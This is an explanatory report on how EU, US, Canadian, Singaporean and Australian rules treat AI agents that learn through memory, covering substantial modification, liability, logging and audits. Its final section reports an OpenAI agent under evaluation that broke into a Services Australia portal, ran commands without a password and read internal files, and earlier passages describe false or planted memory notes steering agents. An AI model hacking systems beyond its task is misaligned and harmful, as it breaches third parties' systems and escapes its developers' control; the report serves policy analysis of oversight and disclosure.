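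The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Under Recital 128, automatic changes to a system's algorithm and performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the conformity assessment. The provider must also describe these changes in its instructions to deployers.

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to screen job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the changes are likely to be substantial. It is harder to tell whether a change is substantial when the retailer retrains the software on the latest year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or when the vendor replaces the underlying model. That depends largely on what the initial assessment covered. A vendor that assesses a wider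 range of future changes does more work before launch and leaves less to whoever makes the changes.

Schnurr's hospital example exposes a gap in the definition of a substantial modification. One system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives ratings unlike those its vendor tested it with, and it may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. The combined risk has changed, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification. An agent that combines a model, a memory program and tools from different firms could go wrong in the same way.

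### Whether a growing memory is a modification

Consider a recruiting agent whose provider assessed it with an empty memory. After six months of use, its memory contains 3,000 notes.

There is a good argument that an agent is not modified in the legal sense when it writes a new note to its memory. The provider assessed the agent together with the program that writes the memory, and that program has not changed. On this view, the note is only new data. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and Recital 128 describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits memory well. If every note counted as a modification, an agent that wrote 20 notes a day would need 20 assessments a day.

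The opposite argument rests on the wording of the definition, which covers any "change to an AI system", with no exemption for stored data and no requirement that a person make the change. Schnurr lists revised system prompts and additional data sources among the changes that can alter a system's risks, and a retrieved note, like a prompt, reaches the model as text in the working context. The effect can be large, and Zhao and colleagues found that memories of harmless tasks made agents carry out harmful ones more often. The learning exception also covers only changes that the provider determined and assessed beforehand, and a provider that writes "the agent will learn from its users" in its documentation has determined very little about those changes.

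A recital to a related EU law, the 2024 Product Liability Directive, refers to substantial modifications that happen "due to the continuous learning of an AI system". The directive has its own definition of "substantial modification", so the recital does not settle what the term means in the AI Act, but it makes a blanket exemption for learned changes hard to defend.

The argument from effects is stronger, but it does not mean that a growing memory is in itself a modification. That depends on whether the notes take the agent beyond what the provider assessed. The table applies this test to four hypothetical notes.

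| Note in the recruiting agent's memory | Probable result |
|---|---|
| "Applicants prefer calls after 5 p.m." | No substantial modification, because the note affects none of the requirements |
| "Warehouse jobs need a forklift licence." | None, if the provider declared that the agent learns job criteria and tested it with such notes |
| "Reject anyone with a career gap of over a year." | Probably a substantial modification, because the note may exclude many parents and the provider never assessed this |
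| "Managers also want scores for promotions." | Unclear, because the agent's use has changed but the provider's stated purpose has not |

The last case is unclear because the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An agent that gradually takes on a new use does not change any of these documents. Employees who start relying on its promotion scores may have changed the purpose themselves.

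Many small notes may also add up to a large change, and the Act gives no measure for this. A provider could set limits in its conformity assessment, such as a maximum difference in selection rates between groups, and use drift tests to check that each snapshot stays within those limits. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr would like them to include thresholds where feasible and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. Because the duties do not apply yet, no court has had to choose between the two arguments.

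### When the deployer becomes the provider

A company that uses a high-risk system has fairly limited duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs. Under Article 25, however, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system;
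- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company that builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of a general chatbot therefore becomes a provider, even if it doesn't change the chatbot's code. Schnurr finds it less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when its HR staff screen applicants by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If so, many employers could become providers without realising it.

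The new provider has to run a quality management system, arrange the conformity assessment, keep technical documentation for ten years and correct any faults. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but the current text of Article 25 still requires it to hand over the relevant documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The Omnibus made failure to do so punishable. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which gives vendors of general-purpose agents a reason to put that restriction in their terms.

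Article 25 is written for changes that somebody makes, so it is hard to apply to agents that change themselves. In the purchasing example, a supplier wrote the false claim, the memory program stored it, and the staff just kept using the agent. Schnurr considers the rule similarly ill-suited to agents whose own actions take them into a high-risk area that nobody deployed them for. This problem resembles the philosophers' responsibility gap but is narrower, because the original provider keeps its duties until somebody else takes them over.

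Dividing a high-risk task among several agents probably won't exempt it from the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

### Logs and feedback loops

Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events relevant to identifying a risk or a substantial modification. If a note in memory can amount to a substantial modification, the harness has to log memory writes, which an ordinary log of tool calls omits.

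Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough to trace the supplier's email, but it is hardly suitable for an agent that acts on older notes. If a vendor hosts the harness, the deployer may control few of the logs and should secure access to the rest by contract.

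Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A recruiting agent would create such a feedback loop if it rejected applicants with career gaps, recorded that the people it selected did well, and cited those records in its next decision. Because the provision refers to "possibly biased outputs", it less clearly covers an ordinary false belief like the exemption for small orders.

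The same article requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Its examples include manipulated training data and deceptive inputs. They do not include entries planted in an agent's memory, but the general wording probably covers those.

### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act allows providers to determine changes in advance but says little about how. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised such plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. For software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, the procedure would run as follows:

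1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from two more types of scanner. A plan to "improve over time" would be too vague. Each change must keep the device within its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with the results that the new version must achieve, and the way the manufacturer will release the update and inform users. For example, the software might have to find at least 90% of strokes in a set of scans that its developers have not used before.
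3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and its authorisation covers both.
5. After launch, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it fails, the manufacturer does not release it. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary rules and may need a new submission.

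A similar plan for the purchasing agent could let it update prices, delivery times and contact names in its memory, but nothing about quotations or approvals. The harness would check each new note against the plan before admitting it. The supplier's claim would fall outside the plan, so an employee would have to decide whether to admit it.

The FDA's procedure works best for a manufacturer that releases a limited number of versions and can measure whether each is better. An agent may write notes after every task, and testing it each time would be expensive. A program must also decide which notes the plan allows, and if that program is a model, it will sometimes be wrong, particularly when a note about delivery times also contains a remark about quotations. Changes to the model or the harness fit the procedure much better because they arrive as separate versions that a company can test before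 release.

### Compensation for a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new rules cover damage to natural persons, so the company could not use them to recover the extra cost of its paper. They apply only to products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, and they cover software, including AI. A victim has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove negligence.

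A home-heating agent might remember that its owner likes warm rooms, gradually stop observing the boiler's safety limit and injure a guest. Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after launch. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, mentioned only continued learning. One of the directive's recitals adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, so the heating agent's manufacturer would have a weak defence if it argued that the agent learned the behaviour by itself.

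The guest will seldom know what was in the agent's memory. Article 9 helps by letting a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the guest has made a plausible case. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must take trade secrets into account. Article 10 then provides several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut:

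- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It can presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure and the guest shows that they are likely.

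The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, but the directive limits what a firm could gain by keeping no logs. A recital extends the presumption about safety requirements to products that lack the logging capability required by law. Where no law requires logs, a court may still find that their absence makes it excessively difficult for the guest to prove the claim.

A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at launch, but not if the defect came from software, including updates, or from a substantial modification within its control. It can also escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for a memory that drifts, because researchers have published experiments on memory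 drift since 2025.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. When the agent learns, much of the dispute will therefore be about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and saved tests and memory logs can help either side.

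A Canadian tribunal rejected the defence without such a law. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, although a page it linked to ruled out applications after the journey. Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

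The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also involved a wrong answer rather than an agent that had learned something, but the evidence problem was similar. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, while the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Without the screenshot, he would have needed the airline's records to prove his claim.

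### Voluntary rules and yearly audits

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data before deployment and decide which actions need a person's approval, especially irreversible ones. It also recommends that they then test the agent and keep monitoring it in use. The framework warns that people who approve many requests come to trust the system too readily, and recommends checking whether their oversight works. Compliance is voluntary, and organisations remain answerable under existing law for what their agents do. A company that followed the framework would have a better case that it had taken reasonable care.

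Laws that require outside audits of deployed AI are still rare and usually cover one kind of decision. New York City has enforced such a law for automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. A recruiting agent could be audited in January, save a note about career gaps in February that changes how it ranks candidates, and stay in use until the next January without another audit.

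### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages released to parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agent made the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file.

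| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff begin to assess the email |
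| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI's notice arrived 83 days after the breach. Finding and documenting the breach took up to 54 of those days, and OpenAI waited at least another 29 before emailing the notice. The government then took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

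At the hearing, Kwon apologised and called OpenAI's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had declined to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also said staff had seen the breaches as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

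No one at the hearing is reported to have blamed the agent instead of OpenAI. The company described the breach as accidental and said its models had taken actions it did not intend, but accepted that it had to answer for them. The hearing established that OpenAI owed an explanation, but legal liability was still undecided on 6 October, when the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

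The case also shows how much the victim depended on the agent's developer. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI had found the breach in a review of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its statement that it found no evidence of access to patient records was an important early source for the government. The government then checked its own logs and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

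Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to set a standard for its own voluntary disclosures. The government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI supports. The EU's AI Act would be a poor model for a rule meant to cover this case, because its reporting duty covers high-risk systems and "serious incidents", such as death, serious damage to health or property, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reading aggregate health statistics and internal file names would probably not count as a serious incident.

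Under a 48-hour deadline starting at discovery, Services Australia would have heard about the breach by mid-August instead of September, but still eight weeks after it happened. Earlier notice would have required OpenAI to watch its agents while they ran. Kwon says the company now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use, and that this let it report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.
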